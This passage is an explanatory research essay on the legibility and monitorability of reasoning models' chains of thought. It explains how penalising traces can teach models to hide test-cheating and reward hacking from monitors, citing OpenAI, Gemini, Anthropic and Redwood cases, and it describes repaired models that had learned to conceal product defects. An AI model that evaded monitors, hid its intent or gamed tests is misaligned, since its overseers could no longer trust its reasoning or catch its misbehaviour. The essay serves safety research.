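The mathematics score fell by 19 points after the imitation stage, a drop that DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. The score recovered most of this loss during training with the language reward. The stages differ in too many ways to isolate how much making the traces readable lowered the score.

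Some language mixing remained. DeepSeek says that R1 might reason and respond in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions in these other languages, models distilled from R1 mixed languages more than the models they started from.

### Scoring illegible traces

Counting foreign words misses text that is in the right language but makes no sense. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports that Jose (2025) used an AI judge to look for such semantically meaningless text. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes some of Jose's average scores, where higher means less legible. R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 4.30, Alibaba's QwQ 3.78 and the models distilled from R1 about 3.3.

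The gap between R1-Zero and R1 is surprisingly small, given the effort DeepSeek put into making R1 readable. That effort may have done little to prevent meaningless text, or the judge may have been reacting to something else. The commenter doubts the result for R1 because its traces were usually legible in regular use. The essay's author read hundreds of traces from open models and couldn't reproduce the unintelligible ones in a way that felt natural. Another commenter says Jose's reply showed that faults at the companies hosting the models were not enough to explain the gibberish.

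Jose's scores also seem to conflict with those of Emmons and colleagues, who found legibility of at least 97% in five models, including R1. But they graded only traces from problems the models had solved, which excludes attempts in which a model got lost. They also asked whether a person could follow the reasoning, and a mostly clear trace with a meaningless passage might still pass that test.

Difficulty affects readability too. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that switching between English and Chinese correlates with how hard the question is. It compared models at successive stages of development and identified reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the main trigger. Tests on easy questions may therefore overstate how readable traces are on hard ones, where people most need to check them.

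### Shorthand, leftovers or drift

Unreadable text has three main explanations, and each may be right about different cases. The text could be shorthand that lets the model reason better or in fewer tokens. It could be leftover habits that don't help the model but that training reinforced because they happened to occur in traces with right answers. Or it could still help the model reach the answer, but with wording that has drifted because nothing rewards the model for staying readable.

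Three interventions would help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Delete the odd text | Translate it into plain language | Reward plain language from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls or traces get longer | Lasting cost |
| Leftovers | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Drift | Accuracy falls | No loss | Little or no loss |

A researcher could measure the effect of deleting or translating part of a trace by comparing continuations sampled from the original and edited text, much as VinePPO samples continuations to estimate prefix values. Repeating the training run would be another test, because useful shorthand should tend to reappear, while leftovers and drift should often produce different words each time.

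A commenter on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* describes chanting "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind, and suggests that certain tokens may do something similar for a model. If so, deleting or translating such words could reduce accuracy even if they carried no information. The table leaves out this possibility.

The best evidence that language mixing is useful comes from *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. On MATH-500, a model that could switch freely between English and Chinese was significantly more accurate than the same model restricted to one language. But the restriction applied only after training, so it may have hurt accuracy simply by blocking mixing that the model had learned to rely on. DeepSeek's experiment avoids this problem because its model was trained with the language reward, and its mathematics scores hardly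 changed. Together, the results suggest that a trained model may depend on mixing even though it could have learned to do without it, at least in mathematics. DeepSeek's model did slightly worse at coding, so mixing could still have a real benefit.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its results. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Switching out of a language the model handles poorly is therefore useful, though it makes the trace harder for the person who asked the question to read.

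The abbreviations in DeepSeek-V3.2's clipped notes don't save tokens, although the notes look like a response to its length penalty. *The unintelligibility is ours* points out that "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. One passage took 92 tokens with abbreviations and 89 with the full words. The essay argues that the model is imitating hurried human notes. In one example, the model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, replacing the last character with one pronounced the same way. People easily make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, which the model doesn't do.

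This is good evidence against a newly invented, efficient code, but weaker evidence against useful shorthand in general. The token count was for text with the full words restored but the verbs still missing, and leaving out verbs does save tokens. A length penalty could therefore favour a terse human style as a whole, including abbreviations that don't save tokens.

o3's vocabulary probably has more than one cause. Words such as "watchers" refer to something, so they aren't meaningless leftovers, and their changing use during training fits drift. Strings such as "disclaim disclaim" are harder to explain as shorthand, because repeating a word costs tokens. A co-author of OpenAI's study writes in the essay's comments that the extreme repetition seems to come almost entirely from safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model directly on traces. Before that stage, the text had drifted but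 contained little of this repetition. If this is right, answer-only rewards didn't cause the most notorious examples, and training on traces made them less readable.

Comparisons between developers can't settle how much drift to expect by default. One commenter argues that no other developer's models write anything as strange as o3 did, although some are more capable and probably had more reinforcement learning. He suspects that o3 had an unlucky starting point. The co-author replies that other models may write tidy English because their developers trained on the models' traces, deliberately or by accident. Developers rarely publish enough detail to tell, and a newer model may inherit its style from an older model's traces. A clean test would be to train the same base model several times, rewarding only the answer, and have people check samples from each stage of training for words whose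 meaning had changed.

### Legibility in 2026 models

Recent measurements don't show a uniform decline in legibility. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October. All three companies report some evidence about legibility, but they define and measure it differently. Google DeepMind calls the traces of Gemini 4 Argon "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

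Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish an average readability score for each type of task, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the scores, and researchers would calibrate it against human ratings. They also note that OpenAI added plain-language interpretations to trace excerpts in a recent report on misbehaving agents, and they presume it did so because the originals were hard to read.

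Language mixing rose in at least one OpenAI model. According to Apollo Research results in the model's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, about 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, roughly 34 times GPT-5's 0.016%. According to a longer quotation in the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, the foreign words often made sense in context but were more frequent when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

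Roytburg and colleagues tested whether weaker models could use a trace, rather than asking a judge to rate it. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. They then had two small models finish each problem from progressively longer openings of the trace. The main score, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across all the openings. If they solve 20% of problems with openings up to half the length of the trace and 80% with longer ones, the score is 50%.

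More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. Adjusting for trace length barely changed the correlation. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were clear exceptions to the pattern, ranking third and fourth for accuracy but first and third for transfer utility.

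Capable models may skip steps that a weaker reader needs, so a trace in fluent English can still be hard to follow. However, the test included only problems that all the large models had solved, and a small language model isn't a good substitute for a human reader. For instance, a switch into Chinese may not affect the small model much.

### More informative or only better-looking

A language-consistency reward measures very little of what makes a trace readable. "Disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" consists entirely of English words, so DeepSeek's formula would score it as fully consistent. The formula would also not detect a model using "watchers" with a private meaning.

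A model can satisfy a language detector without writing properly in the language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined M-Thinker, which was trained with both a language detector and a stronger model that judged how well each trace agreed with an English one. M-Thinker often wrote low-quality text full of Chinese and English words. The paper's explanation is that the model kept reasoning in its stronger languages to score well with the judge and added just enough of the target language to pass the detector.

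Readable text can also leave out what matters. In the example of the copied answer key, a language reward might leave the arithmetic garbled but in English, and a stronger readability reward might produce a clean factorization. Neither reward would give the model a reason to mention that it copied "24". Emmons and colleagues therefore score legibility separately from coverage, the completeness of the reasoning.

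Readability is still valuable when the relevant information is already in the trace. A person who doesn't read Chinese can't check a step written in it, and a monitor may overlook reasoning about "watchers" if it doesn't detect the meaning the word has acquired. Translating such passages would make the trace more useful without adding information. To find out whether a readability reward makes traces more useful, developers would have to compare how many errors or hidden influences a reader detects in traces from models trained with and without it. DeepSeek's experiment compared only language consistency and benchmark scores.

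Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that short traces with little repetition don't necessarily help a weaker reader. Magistral Small, from a family that Mistral trained to reason in the user's language, wrote some of the shortest and least repetitive traces of the 12 models but ranked last for transfer utility. The language reward may not be responsible, since the models differ in many other ways. Transfer utility helped predict how well weak monitors could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it was less predictive for questions that depend on facts. The scores of openly available reward models did not track transfer utility, so a developer who used such a model to reward better traces might not get traces that help a weaker reader.

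## What happens when the trace itself is graded

A readability reward scores the trace's style. A developer can also grade its content, for example by having another model read the trace and reduce the reward if it mentions a plan to cheat on a test. The developer wants to stop the cheating, but the penalty depends on whether the trace mentions it.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Suppose the prompt for the divisors question again contains a stray "24" from the answer key. A checker gives 1 for the right answer, and a second grader subtracts 1 if the trace includes a statement that the model copied the answer.

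| Trace | Checker | Penalty | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and says so | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Copies without saying so | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Works out 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Tries to work it out and gets 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A model can avoid the penalty by no longer copying, or by continuing to copy without mentioning it. Training reinforces both equally because both earn a reward of 1.

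Let $m$ be the share of copying traces that mention the copying, and suppose the model gets the right answer half the time when it does the work. A copying trace gets a reward of 1 if it leaves out the copying and 0 otherwise, so training always makes mentions rarer. The average reward is $1 - m$ for copying and 0.5 for working, so training makes copying rarer while $m$ is above 0.5 and more common once $m$ falls below 0.5.

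| Copying traces that mention it | Average reward for copying | Average reward for working | Effect on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | Discourages it |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 | Encourages it |

Suppose the model starts by copying in half its attempts and mentions it in 90% of those. If a separate parameter controls each choice, following the exact policy gradient first cuts copying to about 7% of attempts. By then only half of the copying traces mention it, so copying earns the same average reward as working out the answer. After that, copying becomes more common again and mentions keep getting rarer. A developer who stopped the run early would see only the drop in copying and report a success.

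This reversal happens only because copying gets more reward than trying to solve the problem once the model stops mentioning that it copies. If the model could always solve the problem, silent copying would have no advantage and would not return. Penalties on the trace are therefore riskiest for problems that the model can't yet solve. The example may also help explain why earlier studies disagree. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that models learned to obfuscate their reasoning in some experiments, while in others the trace stayed legible despite pressure on it.

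### OpenAI's 2025 experiment

The best-known demonstration is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a model to repair small codebases and rewarded it when all the unit tests passed. The model could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. A program counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after its edits to the tests were undone.

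With only this reward, the model cheated more and more, and GPT-4o caught nearly all the cheating by reading the traces. The team then added the verdict from this kind of monitor to the reward. At first this produced a more capable model that cheated no more than the original. With further training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its traces no longer revealed its intent to cheat.

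### A small Gemini run

Google has published figures from a small run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google reported the accident in its announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), and gives the details in its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes.

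During training, hacking-related wording in the traces fell by 61%, while solution features associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the trace never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, as their signs in the solutions did. For every 100 hacks at the start, the totals would be as follows.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
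| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while those mentioned in the traces fell by only a tenth. A developer who tracked hacking by the wording of the traces would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

By contrast, the wording stayed roughly constant in the comparable run described earlier, where the grader could not see the traces. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, cheating also became more common when nothing penalized the trace.

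### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers who intend not to grade traces have repeatedly done so by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes three cases at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error exposed the trace to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. The older Opus 4 was also trained this way, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

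A grader that can see a trace may ignore it, so exposure does not always lead to a penalty. But the 8% error should have been easy to find. Redwood suggests reading exactly what the reward function received in 100 random episodes. If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that all 100 are clean is about 0.02%. If it affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is 99%. An automatic test would work better for rare errors. It changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

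Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, but he doubts these accidents are the main reason. He expects training against traces mostly changes what a model tends to write when it doesn't need to write out its reasoning, and does little to help it reason without writing.

OpenAI built a system to detect trace grading, ran it on past training, and found that it had graded some traces by accident. In some of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, the language models that scored attempts could also read the traces. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes the problem and concludes that it was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Redwood Research saw a draft and published its own assessment, *A review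 of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence.

- Graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the trace.
- The monitorability score introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
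- In separate experiments, OpenAI graded traces on purpose and found that various amounts of training didn't change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It still has doubts about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect.

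### How much weak pressure is too much?

Comparing the graders can detect only fairly large effects. Two graders that can't see the trace might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ slightly. If seeing the trace changed 1% of the scores, the comparison could easily miss it.

A small effect can still matter because training adds it up over a very large number of traces. Redwood uses a simple approximation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the standard deviation of the part of the reward that depends on the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the whole reward. Training on $N$ traces should then change the traces about as much as training on

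$$N_{\text{eff}} = \varepsilon N$$

traces whose reward depends on nothing else. This holds for the plain policy gradient with small steps, where each update is proportional to the advantage.

Redwood guesses that training GPT-5.4 Thinking might have used ten trillion tokens, or a billion traces at an assumed 10,000 tokens each. OpenAI says the affected grader scored 1.5% of the traces.

| Condition | Share of all traces | Number of traces |
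|---|---|---|
| The grader could see the trace | 1.5% | 15 million |
| Seeing it changed the score in 1% of those cases | 0.015% | 150,000 |
| Seeing it changed the score in 0.1% of those cases | 0.0015% | 15,000 |

The review also gives 0.015% for the last case, but 1.5% of 0.1% is 0.0015%. The middle row exaggerates the effect because it assumes that each changed score flips from one extreme to the other. Even so, Redwood thinks the remaining pressure could be greater than in almost all the published research on how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the real scale of its training but treats it as commercially sensitive.

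The approximation would also fail if a developer divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does. This can turn a tiny difference in score into a full-sized advantage, as it does with length and language rewards. On questions the model always gets right, the grader's slight preference for some traces over others would then become the entire training signal. OpenAI hasn't said how it normalizes rewards, so this may not apply to its models.

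Redwood's other doubt is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning such goals without changing anything that OpenAI's monitorability score measures. This is an extreme case of the mechanism in the divisors example. If the model never acts on the goal during training, it loses no reward by leaving the goal out of the trace, and nothing in the reward weakens the goal itself.

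OpenAI's deliberate experiments don't settle this, because they tested other properties, such as how confident a trace sounds, and different properties may change at different speeds. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they consider the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of such goals or other concerning content.

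Even in that case, the model's traces would probably reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. The problem could also spread to new models, since OpenAI sometimes trains them on the outputs of older ones.

How convincing this is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. According to Redwood, the post looks very reasonable if the missing details favour OpenAI, but it would not convince a reader who suspected the company of selecting reassuring evidence. It would help a great deal if OpenAI published the average difference between scores given with and without the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This is close to a direct measurement of $\varepsilon$.

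### Policies against grading traces

The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Baker and colleagues went further and suggested that developers might have to avoid strong pressure on traces. The resulting model may perform slightly worse or cost more to run, which they call a "monitorability tax". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives a reason to avoid such pressure. If training never penalizes what the trace says, the model can learn that it may write anything there, and training then favours whatever text helps it reach a good answer. Google cites its small run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

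Developers can have practical reasons to grade the trace. If a company shows traces to users, for example, the traces have to comply with its usage policies. A model might mention dangerous chemical details while deciding whether to refuse a request, and training it to leave them out of the trace could also teach it to leave out harmful intentions. Baker and colleagues suggest having another model write a summary for users, which leaves the trace itself unrestricted. A summary doesn't reduce the cost of generating a long trace, however.

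Baker and colleagues also point out a weaker form of pressure that a ban on grading traces would not prevent. While training a frontier model, they used a monitor to find exploitable bugs and then fixed them. If developers fix only the bugs that show up in traces, the surviving hacks will tend to be those the monitor misses. The team hadn't seen evidence of this effect.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that training on outputs can also affect traces. Redwood therefore warns activists and company staff not to focus too much on the ban.

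### Rewarding traces that predict the output

If leaving traces alone does not keep them informative, developers could reward informative traces directly. Earlier attempts rewarded a trace when a monitor read it and reached the right conclusion, but the gains were limited and inconsistent. This method also requires the developer to know in advance what the monitor should look for. Bakker and Anwar instead reward traces for being informative about the output in general, without a monitor or labels.

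The idea comes from a paper earlier in 2026 by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output and $Y$ some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If $\delta$ is the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading the trace as well as the prompt, then

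$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

For example, if the mutual information is 0.02 (using natural logarithms), reading the trace can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. Since $Y$ depends on the output, a trace that is uninformative about the output can't help a monitor. Even a trace that contains plenty of information about the output may not help, because it may lack information about the property the monitor is looking for or contain it in a form the monitor can't read.

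To turn this into a reward, the training system samples $n$ traces and outputs for one prompt and calculates how probable each output is after its own trace and after the others:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{i,i}}{\bar p_i}, \qquad \bar p_i = \frac{p_{i,1} + \dots + p_{i,n}}{n}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of output $i$ after trace $k$, and $L_i$ is the number of tokens in output $i$. In the divisors example, suppose each answer is one token, with probability 0.97 after any trace that led to it and 0.01 after any other trace.

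| Trace | Answer | Average probability over the four traces | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| B | 24 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| C | 18 | 0.25 | 1.36 |
| D | 6 | 0.25 | 1.36 |

If the model instead copied "24" from the prompt regardless of its trace, the answer would be equally probable after all four traces and each would get zero. The reward therefore discourages traces that don't affect the answer. But it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, and in the original example the wrong traces get twice as much as the right ones because their answers are rarer.

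Bakker and Anwar add two safeguards. Within each group, all traces above a cutoff get the same reward, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. A penalty also applies if the probability of an output after a given trace moves too far from the original model's. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving traces a private meaning.

### Repairing three damaged models

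To test the method, Bakker and Anwar applied it to three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons.

The first was GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps of training for brevity on science questions. A judging model scored its traces from 0 to 4 for how completely and legibly they gave the reasoning. Training for brevity had lowered the average from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on a broad set of exam questions and 24% on competition mathematics. The absolute scores call for some caution, because an appendix gives the model 3.47 on the science questions after the new training, which is lower than the 3.48 the main text gives it before. The two sets of scores presumably come from different rounds of judging.

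The second was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor that read its traces. The table shows outcomes per 100 attempts, pooled over all runs. A missed hack is a cheating program that the monitor doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a flag on a program that doesn't cheat.

| Model | Hacks | Missed hacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
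| Damaged model | 86 | 85 | 0.4 |
| New reward only | 11 | 5 | 19 |
| New reward and penalty | 27 | 17 | 3 |

The full method cut missed hacks by four fifths, but the monitor still missed most of the hacks that remained. The share of correct programs rose from 11% to 49%. The reward on its own removed more hacks, but many of them became ordinary wrong answers, and only 21% of programs were correct.

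Most of the improvement came from a change in behaviour. When the researchers gave the damaged model traces written by the repaired one, it wrote correct programs 48% of the time, compared with 12% from its own traces. The new training had thus made the model more likely to write traces that led to honest solutions even before that training, and had changed little about how it turned a trace into code. Bakker and Anwar call this replacement. They contrast it with revelation, in which the behaviour stays the same but the trace begins to show it. The higher detection rate among the remaining hacks suggests that some revelation occurred as well.

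The third was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that acted as a customer-support agent. It had been trained on synthetic documents that described a monitor and taught it to conceal product defects. Its traces had become less informative even though no reward had ever been applied to them. Before the repair, it denied defects in 56% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After the repair, it denied defects in 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials. With the reward alone, without the penalty, the model stopped denying defects. The penalty evidently limited the improvement, since it keeps the model close to its earlier behavior even when that behavior was dishonest.

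The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter model whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. Two monitors predicted from partial traces whether the model's response would be unsafe, and their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points on three benchmarks. Evidence that answers came to depend more on the trace is weaker. In the model trained for brevity, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 37% to 42%, well within the statistical uncertainty.

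A trace could earn this reward by containing the output. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge the risk but didn't observe it. They suggest this is because models naturally use traces to reason step by step, and a model can't easily copy an output it hasn't yet settled on. The theory covers only properties of the output, not how the model arrived at it. Cheating is visible in a program's code, but the answer "24" looks the same whether the model calculated it or copied it. The reward would favour a trace that made the answer predictable, even if the trace never mentioned the answer key.

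For example, in the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues trained a model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. A monitor's verdict on the trace also counted towards the reward. The model learned to give negative answers that didn't follow from its traces. With the mutual-information term, the model's answer to one problem followed from its trace but was still wrong.

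The method rewards the trace itself, so it conflicts with a strict rule against putting any pressure on traces. Bakker and Anwar argue that it is safer than training against a monitor because it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. They also tested whether it made the model better at controlling its traces when instructed to. After adjusting for length, they found that the model trained for brevity followed such instructions 6.1% of the time before the repair and 6.0% or 7.0% after it, depending on the strength of the penalty. They haven't yet tested whether the gains survive further training or renewed pressure from a monitor.
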